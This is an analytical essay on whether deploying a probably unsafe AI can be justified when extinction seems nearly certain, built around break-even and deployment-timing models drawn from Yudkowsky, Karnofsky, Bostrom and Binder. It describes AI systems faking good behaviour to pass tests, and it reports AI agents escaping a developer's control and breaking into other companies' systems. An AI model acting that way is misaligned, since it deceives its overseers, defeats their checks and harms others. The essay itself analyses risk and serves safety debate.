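# The expected-value case for deploying a risky AI when doom seems nearly certain

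## The argument and where it comes from

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that humanity is on course to build AI systems it cannot control, and that those systems will kill everyone. Someone who is nearly certain of this can argue for deploying an AI that is probably unsafe. Suppose a laboratory has a powerful AI whose goals nobody has managed to verify. The system probably isn't safe, but if it is, it could stop anyone else from building a lethal one. If humanity is almost certain to die anyway, the argument goes, a plan that will probably fail can still be better than no plan, so the laboratory should switch the system on.

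The same reasoning is familiar in medicine. It would be indefensible to treat a cold with a drug that kills 95% of patients, but a doctor might still offer that drug for a disease that kills 99%. The patient can refuse the drug, whereas a laboratory that deploys a risky AI takes the chance on behalf of everyone alive.

### Why doom might be the default

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than the ones its makers meant to give it. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and warfare. The fullest short statement of that fear is *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads as president. MIRI first argues that nothing limits AI to human-level ability.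 In the board game Go, for example, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong goals because current training methods do not let anyone choose them reliably. A system far more capable than humanity and indifferent to it would be lethal. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

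That much would support serious alarm. The further step to near certainty comes mostly from *AGI Ruin*, a long list of difficulties that Yudkowsky posted in June 2022 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human mental work). Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that the first serious failure of a system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can test only weaker systems, and then have to hope that whatever made those behave well also works for a stronger one in new conditions. He adds that they can't determine the stronger system's goals from its internal workings or infer them from its behavior, since a system that understands its situation can behave well for as long as that serves its goals.

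Developers also have limited time. Yudkowsky expected that about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to, so a careful leader who held back would only postpone the disaster. He thought humanity faces a deadline and has only one try, and that either alone would be a grave threat. He still thought the problem could be solved in principle, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

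Yudkowsky once told a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. Few others give such a high estimate. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" for a broader outcome, that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars and plagues. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given both 10% over twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50%. These figures cover different events over different periods, so averaging them would be misleading. But all are far below 99%, and the case for the gamble at very long odds is compelling only to people whose estimates are close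 to Yudkowsky's.

### Pivotal acts

If careful developers cannot save the world by holding back, somebody has to stop the careless ones. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, meaning a single large action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the graphics chips on which AI systems train and run. He says he would not choose that act, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power the task takes, and calls it a mild overestimate.

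The example also shows why the deployment has to be a gamble. Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and able to do the job. A sponge is safe, he remarks, but owning one does not stop a rival laboratory from catching up six months later. A system that could destroy the world's chips against their owners' will could also do a great deal else. Its operators also cannot check its plan before approving it, because they need the AI for things they could not have worked out themselves.

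Many alignment researchers reject this picture. Paul Christiano, for example, has described more gradual progress, in which no project gets far ahead of the rest and smaller failures serve as warnings before any system can end the world. Researchers who expect this would focus on supervising AI systems as they improve and keeping careful developers in the lead. They doubt that any laboratory will face the choice the argument describes, at least in so stark a form.

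### Survival as a number

The argument compares the odds of human survival under two courses of action. Default survival is the probability that humanity survives if nobody deploys the risky AI. The gamble is deploying a powerful, unverified AI in the hope that it ends the danger from other AI systems. Gamble success is the probability that this works and humanity survives because of it.

The running example uses illustrative figures of 1% for default survival and 5% for gamble success, and assumes that a failed gamble is always fatal. If a hundred planets in Earth's position all held off deploying the risky system, one would survive. If they all deployed it, five would survive, and nearly all of the ninety-five that died would have died anyway. An adviser who cared only about how many planets survive would tell them all to deploy, while expecting each one that did so to perish. When failure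 is always fatal, the gamble offers a better chance of survival whenever gamble success is higher than default survival, however small both are.

The argument favors deployment only because so few planets survive by default. If sixty of the hundred would survive without the AI, deploying the same AI, with the same 5% chance of success, would result in fifty-five fewer surviving on average.

Counting planets in this way measures survival probability, with every kind of survival counted equally. Expected value is a more general measure. To find it, one multiplies the value assigned to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. If extinction is worth 0 and every kind of survival is worth 1, a plan's expected value equals its survival probability. But if some kinds of survival, such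 as permanent tyranny, are much worse than others, the two measures can rank plans differently.

The case rests on four claims: humanity's chance of surviving by default is close to zero; the chance that deploying the risky AI succeeds is small but higher; the only alternative to deploying it is to let events run their course; and the right choice is whichever gives humanity the better chance of surviving. The general form of the argument, that any plan with better odds should be chosen, is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky have each published something close to it, but each stops short of it at a different point.

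### What Yudkowsky and Karnofsky wrote

Early in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that alignment is too hard even by a low standard. He would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors. He would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not ask for a proof of safety or a perfect match with human values.

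Yudkowsky would accept an AI that more likely than not kills fewer than a billion people. That is a shockingly low bar by the standards of any other branch of engineering, but it does not permit trying anything, though readers could easily take it that way. The gamble in the running example falls far short of it, with a 95% chance of killing all eight billion people. Yudkowsky also asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI will leave survivors, which is more than a hopeful guess.

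He also says in the same passage that practically all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to anything less than certain death. A team that got that far could probably bring the risk of killing everybody below 5% with only slightly more effort. If that is right, AI systems with a 5% chance of *success* should be rare, because a team that lacks the necessary understanding has a chance of about zero and a team that has it can do far better than 5%. So a laboratory that believes its system has a 5% chance of success has probably either overestimated a chance of about zero or stopped work too early.

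Yudkowsky does come close to treating the odds of survival as the only thing that counts when, in one sentence, he describes the basic challenge of the field as obtaining, "by any strategy whatsoever", a significant chance of there being any survivors. But he is describing a target that he thinks existing methods miss, and he gives no rule for choosing between two plans that both miss it. He had little hope at the time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls the post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment. Even in that post, he rebuffed readers who defended long-shot schemes on the ground that everyone was dead anyway.

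Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the comparison that Yudkowsky leaves out. In a 2022 essay he imagines an AI company called Magma that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. It has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Magma faces what Karnofsky calls action risk, the risk that it deploys a system with unintended goals and causes the catastrophe itself. It also faces inaction risk, the risk that if it abstains, someone less careful will deploy a system that is at least as dangerous.

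Most of the essay concerns ways to reduce both risks together. Magma can improve its security, strike deals with other companies and share safety findings selectively. A hypothetical international agency can monitor projects and press governments to shut down the dangerous ones, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of force. Magma can also build AI systems that it has good reason to trust and use them to help contain the rest. Karnofsky then considers the possibility that none of this is enough. He writes that it is "imaginable" that Magma and the agency should in that case advocate taking a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned AI, rather than stand by while others deploy theirs. His reason is that a system they deploy now may well cause a global catastrophe, but the systems that others will deploy if Magma and the agency wait are more likely to cause one.

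Like the running example, this argument weighs one probability of disaster against a larger one, but Karnofsky adds conditions. He calls the step "a true last resort" and wants a high bar for taking it, because whoever makes the decision is likely to be biased toward thinking the world would be better off if they acted first. A slight edge in the estimated odds would presumably not meet that bar, so his position differs from "any plan with better odds wins". He also assumes throughout that Magma and the agency are competent and well-meaning and trust each other, which he admits is a rosy setup. He gives no numbers for the last resort, and a "real risk" of catastrophe could be much lower than 95%.

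### The call for a ban

The people with the bleakest forecasts are calling for a halt to AI development rather than a gamble on a risky system. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that holding back only buys time unless all hardware and software progress stops across the whole Earth, a possibility he did not discuss further there. Since 2023, such a halt has become his main demand. That year he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries, and with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. MIRI also changed its strategy that year, and an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI became one of its chief aims.

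Yudkowsky and Soares took the demand to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, which appears in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies, researchers warn*, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone dies.

They held the same position in 2026. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) calls the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with such techniques. He adds that a weaker view, that there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if developers rush, has become mainstream among AI researchers. On 16 September, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on a summer in which AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control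 and broken into other companies' systems. They marked the date "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked everyone to help.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October Soares put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He also said, "I don't think it's inevitable." The summer's break-ins had given him some hope, because they showed the public part of what he had warned about and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. He wants governments to treat rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons. Asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and cut off the supply.

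A ban is a third option. The book's claim is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, so the default chance of survival must also include the chance that nobody does. Suppose someone is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, gives a worldwide ban a 20% chance of holding, and assumes that humanity survives if it holds. Their default chance of survival is 20% plus 1% of the remaining 80%, or 20.8%, which is about four times what the gamble offers.

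## The break-even rule

The last of the argument's four claims, that the right choice is whichever gives humanity the better chance of surviving, combines a view about what matters with a view about how to choose under uncertainty. Separating the two gives five premises:

1. Default survival is close to zero.
2. Deploying the risky AI would give humanity a better chance than that.
3. No third option would give a better chance still.
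4. Only survival counts, so every outcome in which humanity survives is equally good and every extinction is equally bad.
5. Under uncertainty, one should choose the course with the highest expected value.

The conclusion that the laboratory should deploy the AI follows. If only survival has value, a plan's expected value is its probability of survival, and deploying the AI has the highest probability of any available plan.

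The conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise, that doom is nearly certain. If the chance of survival were 50% by default and 60% with the gamble, the other four premises would still favor deployment. Near-certain doom matters because it makes the second premise easier to believe. Few people would claim a 60% chance of success for an AI whose goals nobody has verified, but a 5% chance sounds modest, and it is enough when default survival is 1%.

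Expected value is also less controversial here than in most arguments about risk. People who distrust it usually object to giving up a safe, moderate benefit for a small chance of a huge one. With only two possible outcomes, there is no moderate benefit to keep, so people who trust the same probabilities will all want the better odds of the good outcome, however cautious they are.

A well-known story about FedEx's early days has the same structure. After a lender refused the company a crucial loan, its founder reportedly took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to pay a $24,000 fuel bill. Casino bets lose money on average, but $5,000 would not have paid for the fuel, so losing it would hardly have changed the company's chance of staying in business. The same bet would have been reckless for a company with enough money to operate for another year.

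### Deriving the rule

Here d is the probability of survival by default, and s is the probability that the gamble succeeds. The fatality of failure, k, is the probability that a failed gamble destroys the chance of survival that would otherwise have remained. In the running example k is 1, because every failure kills everyone. But an AI might also fail because it is too weak for the task, or its operators might shut it down before it does any damage. In either case, humanity would still have its default chance of survival.

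Waiting gives a survival probability of d. The gamble can lead to survival in two ways. It succeeds with probability s. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, it fails, and humanity survives only if the failure is not fatal (probability 1 − k) and events then turn out well anyway (probability d). The total is

s + (1 − s)(1 − k)d

With the running figures, the second part is zero, which leaves 5%. If only half of failures were fatal, the second part would add 0.95 × 0.5 × 1%, or just under half a percentage point.

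The gamble beats waiting when this total is greater than d. Moving everything that contains s to one side gives s(1 − (1 − k)d) > kd, and dividing gives the rule:

s > kd / (1 − (1 − k)d)

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the value of s at which the gamble and waiting are equally good. The numerator, kd, is the average amount by which a failed gamble lowers the probability of survival. The denominator is the probability of survival after a success, which is 1, minus the probability after a failure, which is (1 − k)d. When default survival is very unlikely, the denominator is close to 1, so the break-even point is roughly kd.

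One can reach the same rule by counting only the planets whose fate changes. Of a hundred planets in the running example, ninety-nine would die by default, and the gamble rescues 5% of those, or 4.95 on average. It also kills the one that would have lived in 95% of cases, a loss of 0.95. The net gain is four planets. In symbols, the gamble is worth taking when s(1 − d), the rescues, exceeds (1 − s)kd, the losses. This rearranges into a form that is easier to use without a calculator:

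s / (1 − s) > k × d / (1 − d)

Each fraction now expresses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The AI's odds of success must be better than k times humanity's odds of surviving by default. If the default odds of survival are 1 to 99 and half of failures are fatal (k = 1/2), the AI needs odds better than 1 to 198.

The formula can represent a failure that does partial damage, since a certain halving of humanity's remaining chance has the same effect on the total as a 50% chance of losing it entirely. But it cannot represent a failure that improves humanity's prospects, for instance by frightening governments into action. It also leaves out what people might learn from a failure. If the AI fails because alignment is harder than anyone thought, humanity's remaining chance may be lower than d even if the failure did no damage. Neither omission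 matters when failure is always fatal, because then humanity has no remaining chance.

The formula also helps avoid a mistake in comparing the risks of deploying an AI and abstaining. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, weighs these as action risk and inaction risk, which are (1 − s)k and 1 − d in the notation used here. Choosing the smaller risk gives the right answer when failure is always fatal, but it can give the wrong one otherwise. Suppose default survival is 50%, the gamble has a 10% chance of success, and half of failures are fatal. Action risk is 45% and inaction risk is 50%, so deploying looks slightly safer. But deploying cuts the chance of survival from 50% to 32.5%, because in another 45% of cases the AI fails harmlessly and humanity still faces the original danger. Karnofsky doesn't make this mistake, though it is easy to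 make with his terms.

### How much success is enough

The table gives the break-even point for three levels of default survival. The last two columns give humanity's chance of surviving if it takes a gamble with a 5% chance of success.

| Default survival (d) | Break-even point, failure always fatal (k = 1) | Break-even point, half of failures fatal (k = 0.5) | Survival with the 5% gamble, k = 1 | Survival with the 5% gamble, k = 0.5 |
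|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | about 0.5% | 5% | about 5.5% |
| 10% | 10% | about 5.3% | 5% | about 9.8% |
| 50% | 50% | about 33% | 5% | about 28.8% |

A gamble with a 5% chance of success passes easily in the top row and fails in the other two, although at 10% default survival it comes close if half of failures are harmless. Halving the chance that failure is fatal roughly halves the break-even point in the first two rows. It lowers the break-even point by only a third in the last row, because a failed gamble there still leaves a 25% chance of survival, so success adds less.

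At one extreme, k is 0 and failure makes nothing worse, so the break-even point is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. A dying patient, for example, has nothing to lose, medically, by trying a harmless drug that almost certainly won't work. At the other extreme, k is 1 and the rule reduces to comparing s with d.

The running example makes failure always fatal because Yudkowsky thinks that any AI able to do the job is also dangerous. Someone who expects doom for his reasons can hardly assume the first case, though people who defend long shots sometimes talk as if it applied to them. For a person who is nearly certain of doom, however, k makes little difference. Going from harmless failure to certain death raises the break-even point from zero to only 1% in the top row, compared with 50% in the bottom row.

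The level of default survival therefore decides whether the same AI is worth deploying. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues instead that priorities would be much the same for any chance of doom from 1% to 99%. It invites readers to name a project they would reject if the chance were 1–10% but accept if it were 90–99%. Deploying an AI with a 5% chance of success is such a project if failure would be fatal. It is right when doom is 99% likely and already wrong when doom is 90% likely. A reader who works on setting priorities replied that these estimates can determine whether an intervention helps or harms, and gave the decision whether to race for AGI as an example.

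### Ratio and difference

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 5% multiplies it by five and adds four percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but they can give very different impressions of the gain, and advocates of a desperate plan will naturally prefer the first.

Cutting the chance of doom from 99% to 90% makes the expected value of the future ten times as large, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. Cutting it from 10% to 1% also adds nine percentage points, but it raises survival from 90% to 99%, which increases the expected value by only a tenth. A commenter under the same post mistakenly wrote that both changes multiply the expected value by ten, probably after noticing that the cut from 10% to 1% divides the chance of doom by ten.

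Suppose default survival is 0.001% and the gamble gives 0.005%. The ratio is still five, but the gain has shrunk from four percentage points to 0.004 percentage points, or 40 in a million. If a hundred thousand planets all deployed, five would survive instead of one, compared with five thousand instead of one thousand under the original figures.

Both gambles pass the break-even rule, because it depends only on which side is larger, not by how much. That is fine if deployment has no downside apart from its effect on survival. But if it also causes some other loss, such as the years that people would have lived before the default catastrophe, that loss has to be weighed against the difference. A fivefold improvement on a near-zero chance of survival might be too small to outweigh it.

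The same distinction appears in a dispute about whether working on AI risk is a "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands a definite payment in return for a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit. Multiplying the chance by the benefit can make paying look right, though most people feel sure it isn't. A common reply is that the dangers of AI are far more likely than that. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, gave figures from 10% to 99%. It objects that even 10% is "a normal probability" of the kind people reason about all the time.

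In April 2026, Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply appeals to the wrong probability. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a "bajillion", but he points out that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. That is no reason to hand over your wallet, because 50% is the chance of hell whether or not you pay, and the chance that paying changes the result is still one in a bajillion.

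A 99% chance of doom is not in itself a reason to deploy anything. In the running example, the reason to deploy is that it adds four percentage points to the chance of avoiding doom, which is far too much for a Pascal's mugging. With the smaller figures, doom is even more certain (99.999%), but the reason to deploy is a thousand times weaker, because it adds only 40 in a million. Acting on a gain that small need not be absurd, since, as *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out, people routinely act to prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. But the case for acting then has to rest on that gain, not on the near certainty of doom.

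Thornley's stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, but a risky AI can also kill everyone on a planet that would otherwise have survived. The gamble therefore depends on the net probability, which is the 4.95 rescues minus the 0.95 losses.

Some readers thought Thornley had misread the reply he was criticizing. One wrote that people who cite a high chance of doom are usually discussing what society or a government should do, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this for governments, but said that for an individual, the step from "doom is likely" to "you can probably avert it" is too doubtful to leave unstated. He still thinks individuals have a reasonable chance of helping, partly because his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The laboratory with the risky AI is in a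 similar position to the individual. Its 5% has to come from evidence about its own system, not from evidence that everyone else is headed for disaster.

Another reader noted that tiny contributions can be worthwhile if enough people make them, because together they may greatly change the odds. This is a good argument for donating or doing research, but it does little to justify deploying an AI that might kill everyone, since a single fatal failure would leave nobody to make the remaining contributions.

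### Where the disagreement lies

The inference is valid and close to trivial. If only one outcome matters, one should choose the option more likely to produce it. Anyone who finds it monstrous to switch on a machine with a 95% chance of killing everyone therefore has to reject one of the premises.

The premise that no better option exists is easy to accept without noticing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) borrows advice from the card game Magic: The Gathering. The advice is that a player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which unlikely draws could still win the game, and plan for one of those. If one of the remaining twenty cards would win, the player has a 5% chance and should play for that card, even if doing so guarantees defeat when any other card comes up.

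A commenter objected that people facing AI, unlike card players, cannot know all their outs, and that some terrible plans for buying time would look rational "conditional on an assumption that there was no other way". People can make that assumption inadvertently, by forgetting to ask what others have thought of or might yet think of, and a plan built on the one visible out may ruin several that nobody has noticed. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate. He had already warned in the post that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that a player with no outs should look for some instead of forcing through the nearest substitute. Under the break-even rule, the gamble has to beat the best available alternative, which may offer a much better chance than the 1% that humanity has if events take their course.

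The result also depends heavily on the premise that only survival counts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) derives a similar break-even rule but counts years of life. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day, so he doesn't treat even a successful ban on AI as risk-free. People alive now have about forty years left on average. If superintelligence went well and held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then give more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If success added only twenty years, the limit would fall to 33%.

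The gamble in the running example has a 95% chance of killing everyone, yet it passes the more generous of those tests. It offers an average of seventy years of life per person (5% of 1,400), compared with forty under a ban that works perfectly. Measured by survival probability, the ban is twenty times better. Bostrom isn't recommending such odds. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and when he allows for launching later, a high initial risk that safety research can reduce is usually a reason to wait. But the two measures rank the gamble and the ban in opposite orders, and refining the probabilities wouldn't settle which measure to use.

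## What waiting includes: deploying later, learning and slowing down

The default chance of survival assumes that nobody ever deploys the risky AI, but a laboratory that holds off this year can spend another year improving and testing the AI, then deploy it if the gamble still looks worthwhile. Comparing a 5% chance of survival with deployment to a 1% chance by default leaves out this option, because the comparison is only about whether to deploy, and not about when.

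A laboratory that waits can still deploy later, provided humanity survives, whereas it cannot undo a fatal deployment. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". But during each month of waiting, some other AI could destroy the world. The best time to deploy depends on how quickly that risk accumulates compared with how quickly the laboratory's own AI becomes safer.

### Choosing a date

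In 2021 Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. The model represents the danger of waiting as a hazard rate, h, which is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). At a hazard rate of 0.46 a year, for example, 63 planets out of a hundred would survive one year, 40 would survive two and 1 would survive ten.

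Deployment ends that danger but carries a risk of its own, r, which the laboratory takes all at once. In Binder's model an AI that works secures humanity's future for good and an AI that doesn't work kills everyone, so r is simply 1 − s. A laboratory that plans to deploy after t years therefore gives humanity a survival probability of

e^(−ht) × (1 − r)

The first factor shrinks with time because humanity may not survive until deployment, while the second, the AI's chance of success, grows because safety research lowers r. Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile if the second factor grows by a larger percentage than the first shrinks. The first shrinks at the rate h, so the best time to deploy is when the second factor's growth rate has fallen to h.

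Binder then supposes that r falls at a constant percentage rate, λ. If λ is 10% a year, an AI with a 50% risk of killing everyone improves by about five percentage points in a year, and one with a 10% risk improves by about one. In general the chance of success rises by λr a year, which is a growth rate of λr / (1 − r). Setting this equal to h and solving for r gives the risk at which to deploy:

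r = h / (h + λ)

While the risk is above this level, the laboratory should keep working. Once the risk has dropped to it, the laboratory should deploy.

In Binder's first case, λ is 10% a year and the hazard rate for humanity as a whole is 0.1% a year, so the risk has to fall to about 1% before deployment is worthwhile. In his second case, a government fears nuclear war and cares mostly about its own survival. Its hazard rate is nearer 1% a year, so it would deploy at a risk of about 9%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble. He also noted that sharing a safety technique could backfire if it made the AI safe enough to tempt a self-interested government but not safe enough to be worth deploying for humanity as a whole.

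The running example needs an assumption about when the danger comes. Suppose the 1% default survival is the chance of lasting ten years, with the danger spread evenly over them and none afterwards. The hazard rate is then about 0.46 a year. If λ is 10% a year, the laboratory should deploy when the risk of deploying falls to 0.46 / 0.56, or 82%. That risk starts at 95%, so the wait is about a year and a half.

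| Wait before deploying | Planets still alive, of 100 | Chance that deployment succeeds | Planets that survive in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 6 months | 79 | 9.6% | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 63 | 14% | 8.9 |
| 1.5 years | 50 | 18% | 9.1 |
| 2 years | 40 | 22% | 8.8 |
| 3 years | 25 | 30% | 7.4 |
| 5 years | 10 | 42% | 4.2 |

Deploying at once gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving. Waiting the best length of time before deploying raises that to about 9%, even though half the planets perish during the wait. This gain of four percentage points is about as large as the gain from deploying at once rather than never.

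Waiting does so well here because the initial chance of success is low. Over the first year, research cuts the risk from 95% to 86%, which raises the chance of success from 5% to 14%. Nearly tripling that chance makes up for losing 37% of the planets. If an AI started with a 50% chance of success, the same research would raise it to about 55% in a year. That increase of a tenth would not make up for the lost planets, so the laboratory should deploy that AI immediately.

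Deploying immediately with a 5% chance of success is right only if λ is below about 2.4% a year (0.46 × 5/95). At 2%, for instance, a year of work would raise the chance of success to just under 7%, but only 63% of planets would be left to benefit, so about 4.3 in 100 would survive instead of 5.

This all assumes that safety research cuts the risk of *failure* by a steady percentage. Someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless might instead expect research to raise the chance of *success* by 10% a year, starting with a rise from 5% to 5.5%, which is too slow to justify any delay. Whatever form the progress takes, waiting a year in this example is worthwhile only if the laboratory expects it to raise the chance of success above 7.9%, and the laboratory should be able to say what work would do that.

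The timing of the danger matters as much. If the 1% were the chance of lasting a single year, delay would make sense only if λ exceeded 24% a year. With λ at 10%, deploying at once is best if the period of danger is shorter than about 2.4 years. But if the danger were negligible for the first two years, the laboratory could wait that long and raise its chance of success to 22% with almost no added risk. Yudkowsky expected the leading developer to have roughly this kind of head start. Bostrom calls spending such a head start on safety "burning lead" and considers it one of the more attractive ways to pause, because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that the present leaders are only a few months ahead.

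The laboratory also cannot wait indefinitely for a perfect AI. At this hazard rate, fewer than 5% of planets would be left after six and a half years, so deploying a perfect AI at that point would save fewer planets than deploying one today that has a 5% chance of working.

Binder draws a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. If the hazard rate never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct, so any gamble with a chance above zero is better than never deploying. That is correct, but it gives no reason to deploy now, and it holds only if the danger lasts forever. In the running example, the danger ends after ten years and one planet in a hundred survives it. A gamble with a 0.5% chance of success would therefore be worse than never deploying, although it would be better if the hazard were endless, as Binder assumes.

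### Learning before deploying

In Bostrom's model, which counts years of life for people now alive, waiting does much less harm than in the running example. The danger during the wait is ordinary death, at a hazard rate of 2.5% a year, compared with a hazard rate of 46% in the running example.

The best waits are correspondingly longer. For an AI with a 95% risk of killing everyone, the best wait is 15.5 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 4.8 years if it cuts it by half, and 2 years if it cuts it by 90%. Very slow progress also shortens the wait, because waiting then barely reduces the risk. At 1% a year the formula in his appendix gives about 31 years (his table lists 14.3, which is the figure for an 80% risk), and at 0.1% it gives about 17. With no progress, launching immediately is best in the model.

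A reader of the paper worried that nobody following such a model would ever launch. The model counts only the living, and the people alive next year will still have about forty years left to live. If waiting three years is best today, the reader suggested, it will also be best next year, and so on forever.

The formula avoids this as long as research makes progress, because the current risk is one of its inputs. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a risk of 95% falls to 85.5% after a year, and the best remaining wait drops from 15.5 years to 14.5. The model in effect sets a level of risk at which to launch, about 19% in this case, and rerunning it doesn't change that level. The worry is more serious if progress keeps falling short of the forecast. Planners who forecast 10% a year, make no progress and then repeat the forecast would always find the launch 15.5 years away.

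Bostrom describes two other ways a launch could be postponed indefinitely. People who give extra weight to immediate dangers may lose their nerve each time the date arrives. Deployment may also always be controlled by people who are neither old nor sick and would prefer to wait for decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group in the same position will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about it if one dominant actor or international body controls the timing.

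In his more detailed models, the speed of safety research varies. Before a powerful AI exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Progress is fast at first, then slows once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, which starts with the AI already built, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

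In that scenario, Bostrom finds that the best wait before deploying an AI with an initial risk of 95% is 6.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 38%. The best wait is 1.3 years at an initial risk of 50%, and under four months at 5%. In the running example, where waiting is far more dangerous, the same schedule of progress gives a wait of between six and seven months and a 30% chance of survival. Most of that improvement comes from the first 0.3 years, so it depends on rapid early progress that Bostrom's scenario assumes but nobody has observed.

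He sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the powerful AI quickly and then pause before deploying it. Building quickly makes sense only if the pause really happens, because the burst of research during the pause is what makes building the AI early worthwhile. A laboratory that believes it must deploy whatever it has built would gain nothing from that research.

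Research can also reveal how dangerous an AI is, without making it safer. In Bostrom's testing model, the decision-maker starts by knowing only that the risk is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the AI takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly, but the results hardly help to distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

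The best plan is then to launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures. With the schedule of progress above, an AI whose risk really began at 95% waits 8.6 years on average, and one whose risk began at 1% waits 1.4 years. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the five-year period of research cuts risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, testing improves the overall result by about 3% on Bostrom's measure.

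A safety test is worth much less when a laboratory has no good alternative to deploying an AI that fails it. Suppose that five laboratories in a hundred have a safe AI and ninety-five have a lethal one, and that a perfect test could tell them apart. The five would deploy and survive, while the rest would hold back and face the default, which about one of them would survive. The test would therefore raise the number of survivors from five, if all deployed, to just under six. If default survival were 20%, the same test would save nineteen of the ninety-five, for a total of twenty-four. When doom is almost certain, learning that an AI is unsafe is valuable mainly if the laboratory can then repair it and try again.

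Even that assumes the test is informative. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI could fake good behavior, a lethal system might pass every time, and then a pass shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that can learn by expanding the technology and seeing its effects, or by waiting while knowledge improves with time alone. Expanding is risky because the developer can't scale the technology back down, while waiting delays any benefits. The developer may also care less than society does about harms, or gain more from success.

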